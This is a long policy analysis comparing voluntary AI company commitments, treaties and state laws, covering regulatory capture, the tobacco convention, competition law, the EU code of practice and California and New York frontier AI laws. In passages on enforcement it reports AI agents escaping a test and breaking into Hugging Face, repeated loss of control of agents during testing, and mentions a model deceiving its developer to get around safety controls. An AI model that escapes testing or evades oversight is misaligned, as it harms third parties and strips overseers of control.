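Suppose every leading AI company, including the Chinese ones, signs a contract with the others, and no state takes part. The companies agree not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, to pay for a shared team of testers, and to accept arbitration. The people who make the decisions have agreed to the rule, the testers have access to the models, and work can begin next month.

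Companies that sign the contract have no power over those that do not. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves think that many smaller developers may overtake today's leaders, and they warn that a single "breakout" model could do enormous damage. The signatories might also be sued, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law unless the authorities accept their reasons. If a government ordered a signatory to supply its army with a model that had failed the test, the contract would give the company little protection. Natorski leaves open whether companies could sustain a framework of their own while competing so fiercely for the market.

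Now suppose that every leading state signs a treaty with the same rule, and no company takes part. Officials may well choose a clumsy test, and developers may find a way around it within a year. Some companies will lobby to weaken the laws that put the treaty into effect. But each government can order its developers to hand over their results, send inspectors into their offices, cut off chips to a company that refuses, and apply the law to new companies from the day they open. Officials will still make mistakes, but they can demand the information they need to correct them.

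The states could therefore obtain most of what the companies have, by law or by paying for it, but the companies could compel outsiders only if a state gave them the power. If both pacts were available, the treaty would be better, and it would be sensible to consult the companies closely while drafting it.

Neither is available. The Paris Call has only some of the leading companies and neither of the two states that matter most. In November 2026, Finland, Norway or Canada could have a promise from OpenAI and Anthropic or no promise, and it made sense to take the promise. That reasoning supports asking a company to sign while there is no treaty, but not giving it a vote on what the treaty should eventually contain. The signature is also worth most to a government that has no other way to influence the company, and such a government is the least able to respond if the company breaks its word.

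## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of company participation think that even an unenforceable promise from OpenAI carries a risk for Finland or Norway, although it looks harmless, because a company that helps ministers write a declaration is also well placed to influence later laws. They call this danger regulatory capture, a term people use for anything from bribery to a minister agreeing with a chief executive.

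### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation, because the state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products and fix prices. He cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the 1930s let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. A lorry wears out the road equally in both cases, so the difference mainly helped the railways.

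Stigler's firms wanted more regulation than the public needed, but a firm can also capture a regulator to get less. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss cover both cases in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), where they define capture as a result or process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

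Carpenter also set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They must then show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

Other definitions are less strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By that definition, a hospital that persuades a regulator to drop a dangerous rule has captured the regulator. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues require that industry influence lead to an outcome that harms the public interest, but they do not require proof of intent.

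Suppose a government plans to require outside testing of every frontier model before release. A company that asks the government to drop the plan is lobbying, and the minister can refuse. If officials ask companies for comments and then decide for themselves, that is consultation. A company may also sincerely support the plan, perhaps because it would bind careless rivals too. Regulatory capture occurs if the company gets the requirement removed or made ineffective and the public is worse off as a result.

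A joint declaration such as the Paris Call may be weak, but it cannot itself be captured regulation because it regulates nobody. It could contribute to capture if it made a later law more favourable to the companies or persuaded a government not to pass one. The charge against company signatures is therefore mostly a prediction about what governments will do next.

### Studies of industry influence on AI rules

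Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

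| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling legislators which AI risks deserve attention |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and private meetings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers whose work reaches policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives |
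| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |
| Private threats | 0 | Warning a regulator of a lawsuit |

Despite these numbers, most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. There was hardly any regulation to capture at the time. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it worked, and the list may have suggested some of their answers. The sample included no company employees to give the industry's side.

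Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. A large lobbying force makes capture easier, but we would expect to see one in any industry facing its first major laws.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the Bletchley Park, Seoul and February 2025 Paris summits. The Reuters articles from around the first two summits averaged about two mechanisms each, compared with about three for those from around Paris.

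That rise is hard to interpret. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and the change might reflect what Reuters chose to cover. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. The set of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes exaggerating what a product can do and ignoring copyright law, which may be objectionable but do not show that a company has changed any rule. The study is most useful as a list of mechanisms to look for.

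### From a signature to a weaker rule

A company that helps write an international text can influence which problems governments discuss. More than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners made this complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

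In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes the letter's description of the summit as a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculative risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted the summit to deal with people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, and asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm.

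Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The size of the venue does not explain how the guests were chosen. ARTICLE 19 complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that leading AI companies were taking part in the key discussions with only "a very few selected representatives from civil society".

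The letter is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence that companies chose the agenda, since the British government had picked the subject and many scientists with no stake in a company shared its concern. The risks also look less remote now that AI agents have broken into companies' systems. To prove capture, a critic would need something like a draft with a section on automated dismissals, a later draft without it, and a record of companies asking for its removal.

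The nearest thing to a record of capture comes from the EU, where companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues report that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. This pattern is consistent with capture, but it does not show whose objections caused the changes or whether the drafters had other reasons for them.

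Companies can also supply regulators with a ready-made solution. Developers were writing safety frameworks before California and the EU made rules about them. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that voluntary commitments would set the agenda for regulation in this way. But legislators may have copied the frameworks because they were a good idea. To show capture, a critic has to name a better idea, such as danger thresholds set by governments, and show that companies kept legislators from adopting it.

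Officials who do not understand a model must ask someone who does. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that those experts often work for the dominant companies and have an interest in the answer. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where outsiders are bound to lose, much as they would lose an argument with an army about its own statistics.

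Consulting academics instead of companies may not help, because many academics depend on companies for money and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article with seventeen authors, five of whom, including a vice-president of Meta and founders of several AI firms, did not disclose their industry ties. A government has become dependent on a company if it keeps repeating the company's claim after independent tests have contradicted it. The British and American institutes can provide such tests.

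The institutes rely on developers for early access, which gives them a reason to go easy on companies that could withdraw it. Evidence of capture would be a report that officials softened after a company threatened to leave, or a pattern of gentler treatment for companies that cooperate. No such threat has come to light, and Anthropic kept working with the two institutes after they published embarrassing results about its safeguards in 2024.

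The American centre's record since then is more ambiguous. It published its criticisms of DeepSeek's models, but only some of its findings on American ones. Fear of losing access could explain the difference, but so could rivalry with China or the need to protect secrets about unreleased models.

Stigler himself worried about rules that keep out competitors. If an international standard required $5 million of outside testing for every new model, it would add half a per cent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training, and double the costs of one that spends $5 million. For developers that publish their models' weights, a duty to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on publishing them.

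Large developers have shown little sign so far of using international texts in this way. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call, for instance, does not cover copies outside a developer's control. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers were not trying to build such barriers because their products had yet to succeed commercially, a reason that no longer holds. Ball observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

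The interviewees worried far more that rules would be too weak or absent. They cited attempts to win generous EU exemptions for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold for the EU's stricter duties. Some of those who accuse the largest developers of seeking protection also have money at stake. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of certain accusations, and their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

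Voluntary promises could do the most harm by replacing binding law. This effect is also the hardest to detect, because its result is the absence of a law. The clearest sign would be a minister shelving a bill after companies offered a declaration instead. Britain delayed its AI bill after announcing the Seoul commitments, as Birhane and colleagues note, but that does not show that the commitments caused the delay. A government might also delay a bill for fear of losing investment or annoying Washington.

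Elsewhere, the companies' promises did not stop legislation. EU member governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments came out, and California passed a law on frontier models the following year. The risk that promises will replace legislation is probably greatest in countries that have no AI law yet and whose governments are looking for a reason to avoid one.

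### The tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003, requires states to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008, the treaty's members unanimously adopted guidelines on how to do this.

WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse partnerships, non-binding agreements, and voluntary codes offered as a substitute for law. They should not let the industry help draft legislation or include its employees in their delegations to meetings of the tobacco control treaty. The same recommendations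 apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

A government that applied these guidelines to AI could not have signed the Paris Call or announced the Seoul commitments. It would also have to end its non-binding testing agreements. It could still pass a law requiring developers to submit their models, because the guidelines allow any contact that regulation requires. A government therefore loses less by following the guidelines if it has legal power over the developers. Norway would lose a promise from OpenAI and gain no power to replace it.

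The rules have been difficult to apply even to tobacco. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) draws on 115 interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, which had all adopted measures under Article 5.3. Health officials generally knew the rules and supported them. Officials in trade, customs and finance often did not know them, and some saw nothing wrong with working with the industry. A customs official in Ethiopia wanted its help against smuggling. AI policy is spread over even more ministries, many of which buy AI companies' products.

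Some researchers see a close resemblance between the technology and tobacco industries. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared how large technology firms fund academic work on AI with how tobacco firms once funded health research. The comparison is fair when limited to money and conflicts of interest. Both industries have reason to encourage doubt about harms that would justify regulation.

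Cigarettes and AI models are less alike as products. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so a health ministry would be happy to see sales fall to zero. Few governments want that for AI, which can help doctors read scans as well as help criminals write malicious software. Governments and developers conflict over how fast to release models and how much to spend on safeguards, but they can both want a safe model to succeed. A ministry can also raise tobacco taxes without learning a cigarette maker's secrets, whereas AI testers need to see models that are still secret.

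The tobacco rules also followed decades of documented deceit. The guidelines cite a World Health Assembly resolution stating that the industry had operated "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments". Nobody has produced comparable evidence against AI developers as a group, though tobacco's critics also lacked such evidence until courts forced the companies to release internal documents.

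A full quarantine would therefore go too far, but several of the precautions would suit AI. Governments could publish records of their meetings with developers, keep company staff off national delegations, and make advisers declare who pays them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab's summary of a study by Birhane and colleagues, also points to binding rules on contact between government and industry as a lesson from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. With these precautions, companies could still sign declarations, and the public could see how they had influenced the text.

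### Replies to the charge

Companies can capture a regulator without signing an agreement. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements, according to Wei and colleagues. Mistral had no formal standing in the negotiations over the Act. Tobacco companies have never been parties to the tobacco treaty, but they still try to weaken the laws that implement it.

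This reply shows that barring companies from signing is a poor defence against capture, but it does not show that signing is harmless. A company that signs can expect an invitation to the next meeting, and can present itself to legislators as a partner that has already dealt with the problem.

Defenders of company participation can also say that a signature is at least public. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, they could quote the paragraph. A conversation over dinner leaves no such text, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had attended dinners that stretched the official gift limits as far as possible. But outsiders see only the finished text, so they would not know from a company's signature if it had had a deadline removed before publication.

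Some developers have asked for binding rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's frontier model law before it passed in 2025. Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. OpenAI fits that description fairly well, since it opposed an earlier, stricter California bill in 2024. Anthropic's endorsement is an exception because it concerned a specific bill.

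Even a sincere request for regulation is little evidence that the regulation would serve the public, since the railways in Stigler's account also wanted rules. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, which would cost it nothing while its competitors had to catch up. Such a law might still be good for the public, so legislators have to judge the bill on its contents, whoever asked for it.

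A more serious problem with excluding companies is the loss of information. A government with power over a company can order it to answer questions, but only the questions that officials think to ask. An engineer who has just seen a model do something unexpected can warn them about a danger they hadn't considered. Companies are more likely to volunteer such warnings to people they deal with regularly. That is a good reason to keep talking to developers, and perhaps to protect them when they report bad news, though neither requires them to sign an international agreement.

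### Agreements between competitors

When rival developers sign the same text, they may also restrain competition. American and European laws generally forbid competitors to agree on prices or on limits to what they sell. Neither a good motive nor a minister's approval automatically excuses such an agreement. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and in 1940 the Supreme Court held that federal officials' knowledge of the scheme was no defence.

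Two European cases show which agreements between competitors might be lawful. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, because the savings in energy outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do better.

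A promise by developers to withhold models that could help someone make a biological weapon looks more like the washing-machine agreement. But if they also agreed not to offer stronger safeguards than their agreement required, they would be doing much what the car makers did, and customers would lose the benefit of companies competing on safety. A joint decision to delay new models is harder to classify, because it might give testers time to work but also let every company charge more for its old models.

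Signing a general declaration is unlikely to break competition law, since companies that promise to disclose risks remain free to compete on everything else. The legal risk grows as the promises become more specific, but specific promises are also the ones worth having. Governments can reduce this risk by setting the limit themselves, or by having competition authorities review an agreement before it takes effect. They can also keep commercial plans, such as launch dates, out of discussions about dangers such as biological weapons.

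### Countries without a frontier developer

Giving companies a place could also weaken countries that have no frontier AI companies. The twenty companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments come from six countries, and eleven are American. None comes from Africa, Latin America or India. If each company had a vote alongside governments, the United States would in effect have twelve votes to Kenya's one, even if the American companies sometimes disagreed with the US government.

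The imbalance also affects which subjects come up. Chesterman notes that more than two billion people have no internet connection, and that many in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "*missed* uses". Developers have little reason to raise these concerns in talks about frontier risks, and their home governments may not either.

Removing the companies would not stop rich countries from dominating AI agreements, because they have dominated agreements among governments too. A joint text can even help a small state. Bahrain has no frontier developer, but in Paris it obtained the same promises from OpenAI and Anthropic as France did. India used its position as host of the 2026 summit to put testing across languages and cultures on the agenda.

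Who writes the text matters more. A country that is only asked to sign a finished declaration gains a promise but has no influence over its contents. Governments could give countries without developers guaranteed places on the drafting group, pay for their technical advisers, and let companies comment without voting. If companies did have votes, governments could balance them as the International Labour Organization does.

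### Telling capture from useful participation

Suppose governments draft a rule requiring developers to report a serious incident within 24 hours. A company objects that its engineers need three days to find out what went wrong. Officials consult independent experts, who agree that a full account takes time but see no reason to delay a first warning. The final rule requires a short notice within 24 hours and a complete report within 72. The officials publish the objection and their answer. The company has improved the rule, even though it acted in its own interest.

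Suppose instead that the company makes the same objection in private, and the minister wants it to open an office in the capital. Officials extend the deadline from 24 hours to 72 without consulting anyone else, and hospitals learn of a dangerous flaw two days later than they could have. The company may be just as sincere as in the other case. Whether this meets Carpenter's test would depend on what the company intended, but the change still benefits the company and harms the public.

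An outsider who saw only the two finished rules could not be sure what had happened. Governments that want people to trust a joint text should therefore publish the drafts and note who asked for each important change and why officials accepted it. Independent experts need enough money and access to contradict the companies. Governments must also be able to proceed when a company refuses to sign, since otherwise each company has a veto.

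The record of decisions over several years would reveal more about capture than any single decision. Companies that participate usefully sometimes lose, and have to accept a test they called unnecessary or a deadline they called impossible. If companies won every argument that affected their revenue, there would be strong reason to suspect capture, even if each decision had a plausible excuse. The Paris signatories have promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would be a good sign if that framework required at least some developers to run a test they had resisted and publish the result.

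## How law can stand behind a company's signature

If the Paris signatories' common framework recommends a test and OpenAI declines to run it, the other signatories cannot force OpenAI to do so. A government could if its law gave it that power. Such laws often supplement a company's signature rather than replace it.

### Direct and derived obligations

A developer's duty to have independent experts evaluate a model before release is direct if the developer promised it, and derived if a state's law requires it. The developer can go back on its promise unless the promise is part of an enforceable contract. A derived duty still applies if the company changes its mind, but a state can impose it only on companies that are based in its territory or do business there.

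Some arrangements combine a company's signature with state enforcement. A seabed miner, for example, signs a contract with an international authority, and its sponsoring state must make it comply. In AI, the EU lets companies sign a code that explains how to obey a statute that binds them whether or not they sign. California instead requires each company to write its own safety rules and follow them.

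### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are too general to specify which tests an engineer should run, so the Act provided for a code of practice to fill in the details.

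Thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. From September 2024 they took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They published three drafts before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Developers had better access than most participants because they had separate workshops with the experts, but they had no vote on the text.

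*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's X, which had merged with xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The more than 180 signatories listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

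Meta still has to obey the Act, but unlike signatories, it can't point to the code to show how it meets its duties and must convince regulators in some other way. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, and it may take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Signing therefore gives a company a modest benefit that none of the summit texts offered.

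The code also goes further than the Act on independent evaluation. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but does not require an outside evaluator. A signatory to the safety chapter must normally bring one in before the model goes on sale, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. Meta, which has not signed the code, could argue that thorough internal tests satisfy the Act.

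### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

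The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but that a company risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

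Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. The Commission has opened separate online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The Paris Call has no comparable office to receive complaints.

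Incidents involving rogue AI agents in 2026 exposed a possible gap in the EU AI Act. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, but *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. The Commission could reply that an attack on a real company took place in real-world conditions, whatever OpenAI had planned.

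*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also summarises an open letter from civil-society groups and researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and wanted the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. If the AI Office cannot do that, it will often have to take a company's word for whether its model is safe, much as outsiders must under the Seoul commitments.

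Enforcement also carries political risk. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission would have to weigh that threat before it fined OpenAI, even if its legal case were strong.

### Three American state laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Before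 releasing a model, they must publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessment results.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as critical if it causes death or injury, so an agent that broke into a company's systems without hurting anyone might fall outside that part of the definition. The incident could still count if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each, although whistleblowers can sue employers that retaliate against them.

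SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul, but it leaves most of the content to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It’s totally up to them to choose what ..." For example, the framework must explain how the company uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require the company to use any before a release.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking this law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the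 models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this policy does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers privately, though the law also requires a public summary of its assessments. The accusation is easier to judge than a claim that a company crossed its own danger threshold, because anyone can look for the missing tiers. But the Midas Project cannot take OpenAI to court, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company of that size. The case may also lead other developers to write vaguer frameworks so that they have fewer commitments to break.

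Under California's law, a company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did less than two months after the law took effect.

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to make the law stricter. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that it proposed clearer duties to monitor models during training and testing, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The proposal would address a weakness in the law. But it would also let OpenAI help define adequate monitoring while regulators were asking whether its own monitoring had been adequate, so legislators would also need advice from others.

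New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, and applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The largest developers must also register with a new state office, DIGIT, and publish a safety framework.

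New York's penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new university centre will help DIGIT review the frameworks. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The public may report suspected incidents to DIGIT, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but New York residents cannot force DIGIT or the attorney general to act.

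Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits of whether a company complies with its safety duties. Such an audit might reveal that a developer had skipped a test listed in its framework. It would not necessarily show that the model was safe, because an auditor can check a company's procedures without testing the model.

The three laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, so that companies would not face "50 discordant" state standards (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override the three laws or a court could strike them down.

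### When a broken promise becomes deception

A government without an AI law may still be able to act against a company that misleads people. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's general unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and alleged that the company's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

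NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That response may help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were normal for the industry, but it does not address the charge that the company described them misleadingly. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

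California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. It could be far larger if the judge instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

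California's courts have applied this law to a company's public statements about its own conduct. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike in 1998 over letters and press releases in which it defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court held in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters restricted private lawsuits of this kind to people who have lost money or property, so a campaigner like Kasky would now need a public prosecutor to bring the case.

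European law deals more directly with companies that break codes of conduct. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided the claim could have affected what people bought. The White House Accord's promise to hire an outside auditor might pass this test if a company advertised it in Europe, but a promise to support evaluation "where appropriate" would almost certainly fail.

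Deception law punishes a company only for misleading people, however dangerous the company is. A developer that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, has usually deceived nobody. A developer that never described its safeguards faces little liability, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise silence. California has used its power to demand documents, but it still complains that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

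### Treaties that reach companies through states

Two treaty designs would give companies duties without requiring their signatures. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its developers according to international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* adds that developers would need a licence to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and that data centres could refuse unlicensed customers.

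Civil aviation already has a similar system. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until September 2023, even though the failings were the regulator's. Jurisdictional certification would likewise give a developer a commercial reason to want a competent regulator at home, which might offset some of its usual interest in a weak one.

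The strength of the threat depends on the size of the certified market. If the United States stayed outside, Norway and its partners would have to restrict imports of American AI products, and many of their own businesses would object. If the United States and the EU both joined, few developers could afford the sales they would lose by being based in an uncertified jurisdiction.

The conditional AI safety treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* itself proposes, would apply to civilian and military models alike. The national AI safety institutes would work in this order:

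1. They set a threshold of computing power and revise it as training methods improve.
2. They evaluate each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings.
3. They decide whether they are convinced that the risk is acceptable.
4. If they find it unacceptable, the member states make sure that development pauses.

Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and data centres would report how much computing power their customers used. A company could not redefine its own danger threshold under this treaty, although it can under the Seoul commitments. But the institutes would first have to agree on a computing threshold, and those in existing treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

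The proposed treaty would also depend heavily on the institutes' science. The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so officials would have to order expensive pauses on uncertain evidence. Many institutes might be able to closely examine only models developed in their own country, and would have to trust one another's results for the rest. That would be difficult after the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. According to the proposal, the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and neither country has agreed to anything like it.

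### One promise in four forms

The table compares four legal forms of one promise, that independent experts will evaluate each frontier model before release. The third column uses the EU code as an example. The last column assumes a treaty like the conditional one, backed by the home state's law.

| | Company commitment | Testing agreement | Signed code under a statute | Treaty duty on the home state |
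|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check** | Evaluators the company chooses to admit | The government institute, within the access it has negotiated | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | The home state's institute, and foreign inspectors if the treaty allows them |
| **Who can complain** | Anyone, but nobody has to respond | Mainly the institute, usually in private | Anyone, through the complaints tool, with separate channels for whistleblowers and business customers | Other member states, against the home state |
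| **What breach costs the company** | Bad publicity, and perhaps a deception lawsuit | Loss of goodwill and of useful test results | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or loss of the EU market | Whatever penalty domestic law sets, including a forced pause |
| **How the company can leave** | It announces a new policy | It stops supplying models, after any agreed notice | It can leave the code, but must still obey the Act while it sells in the EU | It must move abroad, or wait for the state to withdraw or change its law |

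A company commitment is usually the quickest arrangement to obtain, and a testing agreement may not take much longer because only two sides have to agree. The EU code took ten months to draft, but legislators had spent three years on the Act before that, and another year passed before the Commission could impose a fine. A treaty among rivals would probably take even longer. But California's SB 53 took effect a year after it was introduced in January 2025, so a binding law need not take much longer than preparing a summit.

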